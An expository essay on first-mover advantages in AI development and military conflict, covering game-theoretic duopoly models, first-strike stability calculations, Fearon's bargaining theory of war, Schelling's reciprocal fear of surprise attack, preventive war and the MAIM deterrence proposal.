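# First-mover advantages from AI and the pressure to develop and deploy quickly

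## Being first to attack and being first to develop

A first-mover advantage is a gain from acting before a rival does. Economists, game theorists and military planners all use the term. In the debate about artificial intelligence, it is a common explanation for why companies and governments hurry to build and deploy AI systems. The term covers both the gain from attacking first and the gain from developing a technology first, and an argument that holds for one often fails for the other.

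A first-to-attack advantage is what an actor gains by striking before its rival rather than after it, while both sides' capabilities stay the same. For example, if two states have equal numbers of the same missile, all standing in the open, whichever fires first can destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground. Because the two arsenals are identical, the whole gain comes from timing.

Now imagine two laboratories working on the same AI system, and suppose one of them gets there a year early. During that year it can sell a product that nobody else has, or use the system to speed up its own research, or supply an army with it. Nobody has attacked anybody. A first-to-develop advantage is what an actor gains by having a capability before its rival has it, whether or not anyone attacks. The year is the lead time. Its worth depends on what the laboratory can do with it, and on how much of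 the gain survives once the other laboratory catches up. (Both cases make the rivals alike in every other respect; with unequal rivals the definitions need more care.)

The advantage of developing a technology first and the advantage of attacking first can each exist without the other. *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a study by McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas for the research organization RAND, gives the example of the KH-11, an American satellite of 1976 that supplied the first optical images from orbit in near real time. Having such a satellite first was valuable, but it could not be used to disarm an enemy. The same would be true of an AI system that runs factories more cheaply. An advantage in attacking first can also exist without a technological lead. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), points out that nuclear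 weapons favor the attacker if a state keeps them in bombers crowded onto exposed airfields, and the defender if the state deploys them so that they would survive an attack. Two states with identical bombers on exposed airfields have no technological lead over each other, but each has good reason to fear the other's first strike. Keeping the same bombs on submarines would remove most of that reason.

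McClintock and his co-authors wrote their study because military planners kept using the term "first mover" without specifying what the mover was first to do. They distinguish four kinds of first move: innovating and investing (the atomic bomb), revealing a capability (a nuclear test), maneuvering forces into position (Germany's Schlieffen Plan before the First World War) and using weapons (Pearl Harbor). An innovator's objectives take years or decades to achieve, while an attacker's take hours or days. The study measures an advantage against what the same actor could expect if it waited, not against the rival's position. A state can therefore be far ahead of its rival and gain nothing by going first, or be behind and still lose less by going first than by waiting.

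In game theory's narrower definition, a player has a first-mover advantage if he gets a higher payoff by turning the game into a sequential one in which he moves first. *The Advantage of Moving First Versus a First-Mover Advantage* compares this with the lore of the Western, where whoever draws first wins. In the game theorist's version, the second player sees the first move and adapts to it, whereas a surprise attack works only if the victim does not see it in time. Seeing the first move can also help the player who waits. He has a second-mover advantage if he gains by letting a rival go first, for instance by copying at lower cost.

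### The offense-defense balance

Both advantages differ from the offense-defense balance, an older idea in the study of war that describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, whoever moves first. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, express it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If taking a position costs three times as much as holding it, defense has a clear advantage, but a surprise attack may still be worthwhile. Two armies dug into trenches may be unable to take each other's ground, yet each may gain a good deal by bombing the other's parked aircraft first.

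Fearon instead measures the value to a state of attacking minus the value of defending against an attack. Anything that increases this difference, such as a narrower stretch of water between two countries, shifts the balance towards offense. This comes close to a first-to-attack advantage, and the two would be hard to separate in a real crisis. But Fearon wants to isolate the effects of geography and technology, and he warns against a confusion that matters a great deal for AI.

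A weapon that one side masters early can seem to favor attackers in general. According to conventional wisdom, tanks gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, when few military leaders outside Germany had grasped how to use them. Yet on the front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s, where both sides had tanks and the doctrine for using them, defense was usually judged to have the advantage. Germany's early success therefore reflected a change in the balance of power, meaning which state was stronger, and may be little evidence of whether tanks generally help attackers. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* gives a similar example in the machine gun, which helped the attacker when only one side had it but, together with barbed wire, produced the stalemate of the First World War when both sides did.

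A weapon that lets its first owner win battles may make attack harder once the rival has it too. Fearon expects something like this from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he allows that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize some territory. If several states have it, he guesses that defense would gain, because better surveillance and targeting do the most harm to the side that has to cross open ground.

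### Development and deployment

Development means building a capability, and deployment means putting it to use in products, agencies or armed forces. An actor can be first at one and late at the other, as Britain was with the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but saw its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare with it. Fearon makes the same point about AGI. Even if it produced a brilliant design for drone swarms, somebody would still have to build the factories, and then an army would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. A year's lead in development can therefore shrink considerably before deployment.

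Rivals can react before deployment. According to McClintock and colleagues, the United States considered a Soviet antisatellite weapon operational before the Soviets did, and this belief affected American planning.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology to other actors and through an economy or armed force, also limits the advantage a developer can keep. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* considers two possibilities for AI built for single tasks. If commercial research drives military AI, the technology will probably spread quickly and leave innovators with little advantage. If the important uses come from research done only for defense, rivals will find them harder to imitate and the first-mover advantage will be larger.

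### Economic and military motives

An actor may want to be first for economic reasons, such as profit, productivity and growth, or for military ones. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes both kinds of advantage for the first owner of AI that surpasses humans. The owner might get a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems, or its industry and science might grow so fast that the distribution of power between countries changes. Economic advantages also have military effects, because armed forces depend on an economy to pay for them. Fearon suspects that the most important military effect of AGI may come from who uses it to make their defense industry far more efficient.

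The most extreme result of attacking first or developing first is a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer contest it. Under the demanding definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state with this advantage can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. To gain such an advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. Fearon doubts that economic growth helps much with this. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons still protect it from invasion.

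Whether AI gives a decisive advantage also depends on the size of the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that very advanced AI might be decisive against a competitor with today's systems but not against one whose systems are only slightly behind. If progress is continuous, without a single decisive step, a small lead at each stage may never become a decisive one. This seriously weakens the argument that whoever is ahead will win.

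### From advantage to incentive

An actor's incentive to pursue an advantage depends on how large it believes the advantage to be and on the costs and risks of pursuing it, so the incentive can be stronger or weaker than the actual advantage justifies. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the military gains from having AGI first would be real but limited. Opponents in war avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose, and they also find countermeasures. Heavy firepower would destroy AI-run equipment about as fast as any other equipment, which makes resupply a bottleneck. He concludes that military AI will be destabilizing only if leaders believe stronger claims about its advantages. Leaders may well believe such claims, which would give them a large incentive to pursue a small advantage.

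Game theory represents incentives as payoffs, which are numbers that stand for how much a player values each outcome. The table below gives invented payoffs for two developers, A and B, each of which can take care or hurry. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by hurrying (4 instead of 3 if B takes care, 2 instead of 1 if B hurries). The same is true for B, so both hurry. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. The game is also a prisoner's dilemma, because each player's best choice is the same whatever the other does, but both end up worse off (2 each) than if both had taken care (3 each). In her essay in the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps sees such a dilemma in openness about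 AI research, because a state that discloses its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not.

Knowing that haste is dangerous may not remove the incentive to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe would harm every player equally, the loss lowers every payoff by the same amount and cancels out, so racing remains rational. Suppose that in the table, haste by either developer causes accidents that take 2 points from both. If B hurries, A suffers the accidents whatever it does and still prefers to hurry (0 against −1). But if B takes care, A now gets 2 by hurrying and 3 by taking care, so mutual care becomes a second equilibrium. The loss therefore cancels out only for an actor that expects the danger to come regardless of its own choice. It is harder to say how often real developers are in that position. In RAND's mathematical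 model of the race to AGI, the choice also depends on perceived benefits and perceived risks.

The two states with missiles in the open may face a game like this altered one. Each would rather wait if it is confident that the other will wait too. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how such confidence might fail. If one side slightly fears an attack, the other may fear that the first will strike because of it, and these fears could multiply the probability of war even though neither side wanted one at the start. Schelling asked whether this could happen to two players who reason correctly and understand their predicament.

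### Preemptive and preventive attack

A state attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A state attacks preventively when it expects its rival to become stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. Writers use the terms loosely. For example, Miles Brundage, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, uses "preemptive war" for a war to stop another state from achieving a dangerous AI capability, which is preventive by these definitions.

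Preemption makes sense only when there is a first-to-attack advantage, or when a state believes there is one. Prevention can follow from a first-to-develop advantage alone, because a state may attack if it cannot win the race. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that states will consider both sabotage and military strikes if an opponent seems close to a decisive advantage. The greater the advantage of developing first, the stronger the reason to stop whoever is about to do so, even if the new system would be useless for a surprise attack.

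*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that preventive war over AI will happen. Policymakers with no experience of such a technology are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and bombing data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the leaders in AI are the United States and China. The nuclear argument seems stronger than the one about disbelief, which could end quickly once a system does something that frightens a government. The paper also warns that fears of an AI-enabled first strike, even unjustified ones, might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

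## How assumptions about equal rivals shape the definition

The size of a first-mover advantage is what an actor gets by going first minus what the same actor gets by going second, when only the order of moves changes.

Theorists often simplify the definition of first-mover advantage by assuming that rivals are symmetric, meaning alike in capabilities, payoffs, information and attitude to risk. The second mover's payoff is then what the first mover would have received by going second, so the difference between their payoffs measures the advantage of going first for either rival. When rivals are unequal, that advantage has to be measured separately for each, and one may gain from going first while the other loses. The gap between winner and loser is then a poor measure of the effect of timing, because the winner may have won by being stronger.

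### Two identical firms

In the standard example from economics, two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If a firm expects its rival to produce q, its own best output is (1 − q)/2. When both choose at the same time, each does its best against the other only if both produce 1/3. The price is then 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9.

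Now suppose one firm chooses its output first and the other sees that choice before responding. The leader knows that if it produces q, the follower will produce (1 − q)/2, and the price will also be (1 − q)/2. The leader therefore earns q(1 − q)/2, which is highest when q is 1/2. The follower then produces 1/4, the price falls to 1/4, and the leader earns 1/8 while the follower earns 1/16. The leader also earns twice as much as the follower in the ethanol market in LibreTexts' *First Mover Advantage*, where production does have a cost.

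The advantage of going first rather than second is 1/8 − 1/16, or 1/16. Game theory's narrower definition compares going first with moving together, which makes the advantage only 1/8 − 1/9, or 1/72. The leader gains little over moving together, but the follower earns 44 percent less than it would by moving together, so the main reason to go first in this market is to avoid that loss.

McClintock and colleagues explain that two moves are simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one acts earlier. The leader earns 1/8 only because the follower sees the leader's output and believes it is final. A firm that built a huge plant in secret would give its rival no reason to produce less.

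### When identical rivals prefer to wait

Suppose instead that the firms sell similar products and compete by setting prices. Each sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price, again with no costs. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 1. If one goes first, it charges 3/2 and the other then charges 5/4.

| What the firms choose | Profit if they move together | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
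|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1/9 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Price | 1 | 9/8 | 25/16 |

The leader sets a high price because it expects the follower to raise its price too. The follower does, but stays slightly cheaper and sells more. Both firms earn more than they would if they set prices at the same time, and the follower gains more than the leader. The leader has an advantage of 1/8 compared with setting prices at the same time, but a disadvantage of 7/16 compared with going second. Reports of a first-mover advantage therefore need to state the baseline.

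Esther Gal-Or (1985), in *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages*, found a general rule for identical players. Whether the first or second mover earns more depends on how a player should respond when its rival does more of something, such as producing more or charging more. The first mover earns more if the best response is to do less, and the second mover earns more if the best response is to do more as well.

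Applied to AI, the condition implies that committing first can benefit a developer less than it benefits its rival. Suppose two identical developers are each worse off when the other goes faster. If one publicly commits to an enormous data center and the other's best response is to scale back, committing first is an advantage. But if each developer's best response to a faster rival is to speed up too, a developer that had to commit first would choose to go somewhat slower than if both chose at the same time, because its rival would then slow down as well. Both would gain, but the rival would gain more. Committing first is different from finishing first, which a developer may still want to do for other reasons.

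### Strength and surprise in war

Suppose a very strong state would win a war 90 percent of the time if it struck first and 85 percent of the time if it struck second. Striking first adds only 5 percentage points to its chance of winning. A weaker state that would win 60 percent of the time if it struck first and 40 percent if it struck second gains 20 points, four times as much.

A comparison of winners with losers would rank these cases the wrong way round. After a first strike by the strong state, its chance of winning is 90 percent and its enemy's is 10 percent, a gap of 80 points that is almost entirely due to strength. In the other case the gap is 60 against 40, and all of it is due to timing. (These are the odds for two equal states, each of which wins 60 percent of the time if it goes first.)

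If one side must win, striking first raises each side's chance of victory by the same amount, even when one is stronger. Suppose the strong state wins 90 percent of the time by striking first and 85 percent by striking second. Its enemy then wins 15 percent of the time by striking first and 10 percent by striking second, so both gain 5 points. The benefit of striking first differs between them if they value victory differently or suffer differently from the war. A state that cares twice as much about the outcome benefits twice as much from the same 5 points. Whether either would attack also depends on how much it would lose from war compared with a settlement.

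### Measuring the incentive on both sides

Nuclear planners needed a measure that allowed for such differences. They usually judged American forces by deterrence, meaning whether a Soviet attack would leave the Soviet Union worse off than peace would. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked on the problem as an analyst, thought this left out fear of an American attack. In a memoir RAND published in 2008, he argued that leaders in a crisis might compare striking first with waiting, and that waiting also carries an expected loss, equal to the loss from going second multiplied by the probability of having to. He credited the idea to Schelling, who had written of "the fear of being a poor second for not going first".

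According to *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler 1988), first-strike stability exists if neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. Suppose that a state would lose 40 by striking first, 100 by going second, and nothing if peace continued. Waiting has the lower expected loss as long as the state puts the probability of an enemy strike below 40 percent, the ratio of the first loss to the second. If better-protected missiles reduced the loss from going second to 50, the threshold would rise to 80 percent.

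Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, calculated such ratios at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In slightly simplified notation, the cost to a state is

cost = (D + L × U) / (1 + L)

where D is the share of its own targets that the enemy destroys, U is the share of the enemy's targets left standing, and L is how much the state cares about damaging the enemy compared with protecting itself. Each side has one cost for striking first (C₁) and another for striking second (C₂). Dividing C₁ by C₂ gives that side's index, and multiplying the two sides' indices gives a measure for the pair. A low value means a strong incentive to go first. The choice of L is open to dispute, and Canavan's main justification for adding the two kinds of damage together is that the results are plausible and do not depend much on L.

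In Canavan's example, each side has 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones, and both gradually put more warheads on the vulnerable missiles. With five warheads on each vulnerable missile, striking first costs 0.33, striking second costs 0.74, and doing nothing costs 0.38 (because L is 0.6, leaving the enemy unharmed counts as a cost). Each side's index is about 0.45, and the product is about 0.2. A side that was sure of going first would prefer to strike. But if each has an even chance of going first, the expected cost of striking is about 0.54, which is worse than doing nothing. A side would have to be at least 88 percent confident of going first for striking to be the better choice. In this model, neither side strikes because both are unsure who would go first, so anything that makes one side confident of being quicker is dangerous.

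Multiplying the two states' indices into a single number can hide an important difference between them. Indices of 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.36, and so do 0.9 and 0.4. In the second case, the state with the index of 0.9 has little reason to attack first, while the other would prefer to attack if it put the chance of an enemy strike above 40 percent. It is better to report both indices when the rivals are unequal.

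Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988, but they found that simply reducing the number of weapons did little for stability and could make it worse, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more. An equal cut can therefore increase the advantage of attacking first for both sides. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defenses against the other superpower's missiles would also generally erode stability, though a smaller system against accidental launches or third countries might not. A defense too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so it is most useful to the side that attacks first.

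### Why development is different

Two rivals can have equal arsenals until one gains an advantage by attacking first, but rivals developing a technology can be equal only at the start, because the advantage of developing it first is the inequality that follows. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes two countries with the same choices, information and perceptions of risk. Exactly one develops AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B, which is also positive because it can adopt the technology later. Because the countries are interchangeable, either one gains A − B by being first instead of second.

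In this model, both countries choose their strategy at the same time, and "first" refers only to the result. A state can decide to strike first, but it can only raise its chances of developing AGI first by trying harder. Its incentive to hurry therefore depends on both the size of A − B and how much hurrying improves those chances.

The inequality between first and second movers may be temporary. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* describes two identical firms that can each pay a fixed cost to enter a new market. The first to enter has all the demand until the other arrives, after which they split it equally. Suppose the market yields 10 a year for ten years, entry costs 20, and the follower arrives after two years. The leader receives 20 in the first two years and 40 in the other eight, which leaves 40 after paying for entry. The follower receives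 40, which leaves 20. The first-to-develop advantage is therefore 20 and comes entirely from the leader's two years alone in the market.

### What has to be equal

These examples assume that rivals are equal in at least five ways: resources, payoffs, information, risk tolerance and ability to copy. If rivals differ in any of these, the size of an advantage can change, or the advantage can reverse.

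If one firm has much lower costs, it may gain from going first even where equal firms would prefer to wait. Amir and Stepanova proved this for price competition in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*. In the price example above, suppose one firm has a cost of 2 per unit while the other still has none. The low-cost firm earns 3.13 by leading and 3.06 by following, while the high-cost firm earns 0.13 by leading and 0.56 by following. Both therefore prefer that the low-cost firm go first, and the large gap between their profits comes mostly from costs.

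Unequal military resources can make both sides more willing to strike. In Canavan's three-sided version of the model, a strong state can devastate a weak one with a fraction of its forces and has little retaliation to fear. The weak state may want to strike before it loses its forces. At intermediate force levels, both sides are deterred, but the strong side's incentive to strike grows when the weak side's forces are very small.

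Timing can also matter more when rivals are equally able. In *Decomposing First-Mover Advantage*, Zegners, Bhaskarabhatla and Kretschmer simulated contests in which a small early lead grows because the player who is behind makes more errors. In the simulations, going first helped most when the players were skilled and closely matched. They tested their predictions on 3.66 million chess games. Chess is a useful comparison because one side always moves first, but its players cannot copy each other's inventions or call off the game.

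Information matters because a move can reveal what a player knows. In *Endogenous Timing of Actions under Conflict*, Yoon (2007) studied two players, one better informed than the other. The less informed player wants to wait and learn from the other's action. The better informed player also wants to wait, to avoid revealing what it knows, so they enter a war of attrition in which each tries to outlast the other. A laboratory with an unusual insight could face the same problem if releasing a product showed its rivals which line of research works.

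Two actors facing the same odds can also disagree about whether to take them. A rich company might refuse a one-in-ten chance of ruin that a nearly bankrupt one would accept. The cost indices leave out this difference in risk tolerance. Each is a ratio of two costs, and treating it as the level of fear at which a state would attack assumes that the state cares only about the average cost. Leaders may not reason that way in a crisis, so a state might attack even when the index is reassuring. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) approached the problem by modeling how people make decisions.

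The ability to copy affects development most directly. If one of the two firms in the new market is a good imitator, then when it follows, it arrives after one year instead of two and pays 5 instead of 20. The imitator earns 40 whether it goes first or second, so its first-to-develop advantage is zero. Its rival earns 35 by going first and 20 by going second, an advantage of 15. The rival is therefore right to go first, even though it earns less than the imitator (35 against 40). Someone who compared only the final results would conclude that going first was a mistake.

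### First moves in space

Military planners can discuss first-mover advantage in space without specifying the rival. In 2020, for example, General Jay Raymond said that the United States had to reduce "the first mover advantage" in space, as though it were the same for everyone. McClintock and colleagues argue that planners must specify the advantage for each adversary and each kind of first move. Russia depends relatively little on satellites, and its destructive anti-satellite test in 2021, which left at least 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, suggested that it worried less about international reactions. Because China's growing use of space gives it more to lose, McClintock and colleagues expect it to be less likely to attack satellites first unless political tensions are already high.

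Dependence on satellites increases a state's advantage from attacking first rather than second, but it also increases what the state loses by going to war at all. Suppose that a heavily dependent state's satellites are worth 100 to it in peacetime, 60 after a war in space that it starts, and 10 after one that its enemy starts. For a less dependent state, the figures are 20, 12 and 2. Attacking first rather than second saves the dependent state 50 in satellite value and the other state only 10. Suppose also that blinding the enemy is worth 10 to each state. The less dependent state then gets 22 by attacking and 20 by keeping the peace, while the dependent state gets 70 by attacking and 100 by keeping the peace. The dependent state therefore strongly prefers peace despite its larger first-to-attack advantage, as long as it does not expect an attack.

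Rivals also differ in how much it costs them to undo a first move. The United States built the Global Positioning System first, but its adversaries learned to jam the signals locally for much less than the cost of building satellites. The advantage was real, but it lasted longer in some places than in others. *A Framework of Deterrence in Space Operations*, by Flanagan, Martin and colleagues, recommends fitting deterrence to each adversary's view of risk and to the phase of a conflict, since a move that looks reckless in peacetime may look prudent in a crisis. None of this work includes a public estimate of the size of the advantage for Russia, China or the United States. Advocates of striking first in space rely mostly on war games, and the results of recent ones are not public.

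## Models of war: when striking first pays

In the satellite example, the value of peace was fixed, but states can bargain over the terms of peace. A state with a reason to attack may hold back if its rival offers it enough. War destroys things that both sides value, so some offer should usually leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would fail to agree on one. One of his answers is a large advantage from striking first.

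### Bargaining instead of fighting

Suppose two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so each prefers any split that gives them more than $30 to fighting. Some splits give both of them more than $30 because fighting wastes $40.

In Fearon's general version, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1, such as a disputed territory. A's share is x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both as fractions of the stakes. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both prefer a settlement if x lies between p − a and p + b, and because the costs are positive, such a settlement always exists. The result assumes that the states can divide the stakes and that their leaders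 do not enjoy gambling. Overconfidence can also prevent a settlement. If each person in the example is sure of winning, each will insist on at least $80.

Now suppose that A's chance of winning is F if it strikes first and S if it strikes second. A will refrain from attacking only if its share is worth more than a first strike:

x > F − a

B wins with probability 1 − S if it strikes first, so B will refrain only if 1 − x > 1 − S − b, which is the same as

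x < S + b

A share that satisfies both conditions exists only if F − a is less than S + b, or

F − S < a + b

The left side is the first-to-attack advantage, measured as a difference in the probability of winning, and the right side is the two states' combined cost of war. Peace is possible only if the advantage is smaller than the cost. In both of the table's cases, A wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.4 if it strikes second, so the advantage is 0.2.

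| | War costs each state 0.05 | War costs each state 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined cost | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A will not attack if its share is | above 0.55 | above 0.45 |
| B will not attack if A's share is | below 0.45 | below 0.55 |
| Shares for A that keep the peace | none | between 0.45 and 0.55 |

When war would cause small losses, each state wants more than 0.55, but there is only 1 to divide, so no split satisfies both. When the losses would be larger, each needs only 0.45, which leaves 0.10 to bargain over. With the same larger losses but no advantage from striking first, each would have an even chance of winning and would need only 0.35, leaving 0.30. The advantage of striking first therefore removes two thirds of the room for agreement even when it does not cause war.

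Even when war does little damage, both states would prefer an even split to a war in which they attack at the same moment with even chances. Each could expect 0.45 from that war, compared with 0.5 from the split. But a surprise attack is worth 0.55, so neither can trust the other to keep the bargain. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because anyone who is cheated can retaliate next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

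Because a and b are fractions of what is at stake, raising the stakes has the same effect as reducing the damage from war. Damage worth 15 is 0.15 of the stakes if the dispute is over something worth 100, and 0.05 if it is over something worth 300. If leaders come to believe that control of AI will decide their country's future, their existing weapons become more dangerous. Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect, because they make war so destructive that a first strike can hardly be worthwhile unless it disarms the victim.

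Only an advantage that raises the attacker's chance of winning can rule out every settlement in this way. If attacking merely brings smaller losses than defending, the range of possible settlements shrinks but does not disappear. A new weapon that replaces stalemates with total victories and defeats may even make war less likely, because states that care most about survival have more to fear from fighting.

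Fearon doubts that the extreme case explains many wars. The European powers were at peace with the same military technology before July 1914, which would be surprising if that technology had made every settlement impossible. He thinks it more likely that a first-to-attack advantage makes other problems harder to solve. Leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking early, so a few attempts to show resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

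An advantage to attacking first also gives states a reason to hide their strength. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff put the chance of beating Russia at one in two if the attack began immediately, while Russian leaders were confident that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan might have won concessions by revealing how it planned to fight, but doing so could have ruined the plan.

Fearon takes each state's forces as given. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, let two states choose how heavily to arm before they decide whether to attack. States do best when technology strongly favors defense, because modest forces are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that still occur are long and destructive. When offense has a very large advantage, war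 is likely but tends to be smaller, shorter and less destructive. Welfare therefore first falls and then rises as the advantage shifts from defense to offense.

If this is right, AI that moves the balance part of the way towards offense could do more harm than AI that moves it further. But the lower harm when offense has a large advantage depends on quick wars doing little damage. That is easier to believe of the Warring States periods in China and Japan, which are among the paper's examples, than of a war between nuclear powers.

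### How fear can multiply

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) illustrates the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he suspects that the burglar thinks so.

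In Schelling's example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has some known probability of attacking when he should not, through irrationality or accident. If the rival's probability is 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.7 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) and attacking is worth 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), so waiting is better. The two are equal at 50 percent, and at 60 percent waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth h and suffering one is worth −h, a player should attack once the rival's probability exceeds 1 − h, so when h is 0.9, any probability above 10 percent is enough.

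Schelling found that fear does not multiply between rational players who know these probabilities. If both probabilities are below the threshold, each player can see that the other has no reason to attack, and so has nothing further to fear. If one is above it, the player in danger attacks, and the other foresees this and attacks too. The risk therefore either stays the same or jumps to certainty. Fearon mentions a later argument by the political scientist Robert Powell that rational adversaries would not fall into a spiral of reciprocal fear.

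The spiral does appear in Schelling's work once the players depend on imperfect warnings. A warning system can miss an attacking plane or raise a false alarm over a seagull. A state that becomes more afraid of surprise will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to start a war over a false alarm. This puts its rival in greater danger, so the rival also begins to act on weaker evidence.

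Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 percent plus half of the other side's chance. The first reaction raises the risk from 2 to 3 percent, the next raises it to 3.5, and it settles at 4. If each side adds nine tenths of the other's chance instead, the risk settles at 20 percent. Schelling called this a "multiplier" effect. Even a small advantage from surprise can start it, because each side loses more if it is hit first and so has a reason to act on weaker evidence of an attack.

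Both sides would be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but such an agreement is hard to check because neither can see the other's orders on how long to wait and how sure to be. The same would be true of thresholds in military software. Schelling suggested that a state might visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or pay to improve its rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

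### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

A preventive attack can be worthwhile even if surprise gives no advantage. Suppose A and B divide 100 each year for two years. If they fight in either year, each loses 20, and the winner takes everything from then on. A has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 percent chance next year, when it will have a new AI system.

If B attacks now, it can expect 70 percent of 200, minus 20, which is 120. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 10 to B (30 percent of 100, minus 20), so A will need to offer B no more than 10 that year. Even if A gives B the whole 100 this year, B gets only 110 from peace, so B does better by attacking.

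The war is still wasteful, because both sides would do better if B received 70 and A received 30 in both years. B would then have 140 instead of 120, and A would have 60 instead of the 40 it can expect from war. But next year A will be strong enough to cut B's share to 10, and nobody can force A to keep a promise not to. A's first-to-develop advantage therefore gives B a reason to attack, even though both sides understand the situation perfectly. Fearon explains that the declining state is motivated by fear of the peace it will have to accept later, rather than fear of being attacked.

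His own model has no final year. B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after it grows stronger, b is B's cost of war in units of one year's stakes, and δ is how much next year counts compared with this one. If δ is 0.9 and b is 2, the right side is 0.02. B then attacks even if A's chance of winning rises only from 30 to 36 percent, provided that the rise is sudden and permanent. A has one year in which to compensate B for a loss that B will suffer in every later year.

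If A's chance rises to 70 percent but falls back to 30 percent after a year, then by the same reasoning, peace is slightly better for B than war. In this example, a small permanent advantage is more dangerous than a large temporary one. If rivals can copy an AI system quickly, they have much less reason to attack its developer.

Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power lie behind both preemptive and preventive wars. A state loses power suddenly when it suffers a surprise attack or when a rival acquires a decisive new technology. Fearon believes that preventive motives have been more common than preemptive ones, but that they usually combine with other causes to make war more likely rather than causing it alone.

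A state that is growing stronger may benefit from giving away some of its new power. Fearon gives the example of "compensation" in European diplomacy, under which the other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them make gains too. The equivalent for AI might be sharing the technology before a rival decides to destroy it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of preventive attack as a deterrent. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that bid for dominance would therefore face sabotage, from cyberattacks on its data centers to physical strikes on its computers and power supply, and the prospect of this would deter it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction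 (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

The two-year example shows how the threat could prevent war. If A gives up its new system, its chance of winning a war stays at 30 percent. It can get 80 over the two years in a settlement B would accept, compared with 40 if it continues and B attacks. A should stop if it believes the threat and can prove to B that it has stopped. Without proof, A might continue in secret, and B might attack anyway. B would probably lose less from sabotage than from the war in the example, which makes the threat more believable, but sabotage might only delay A.

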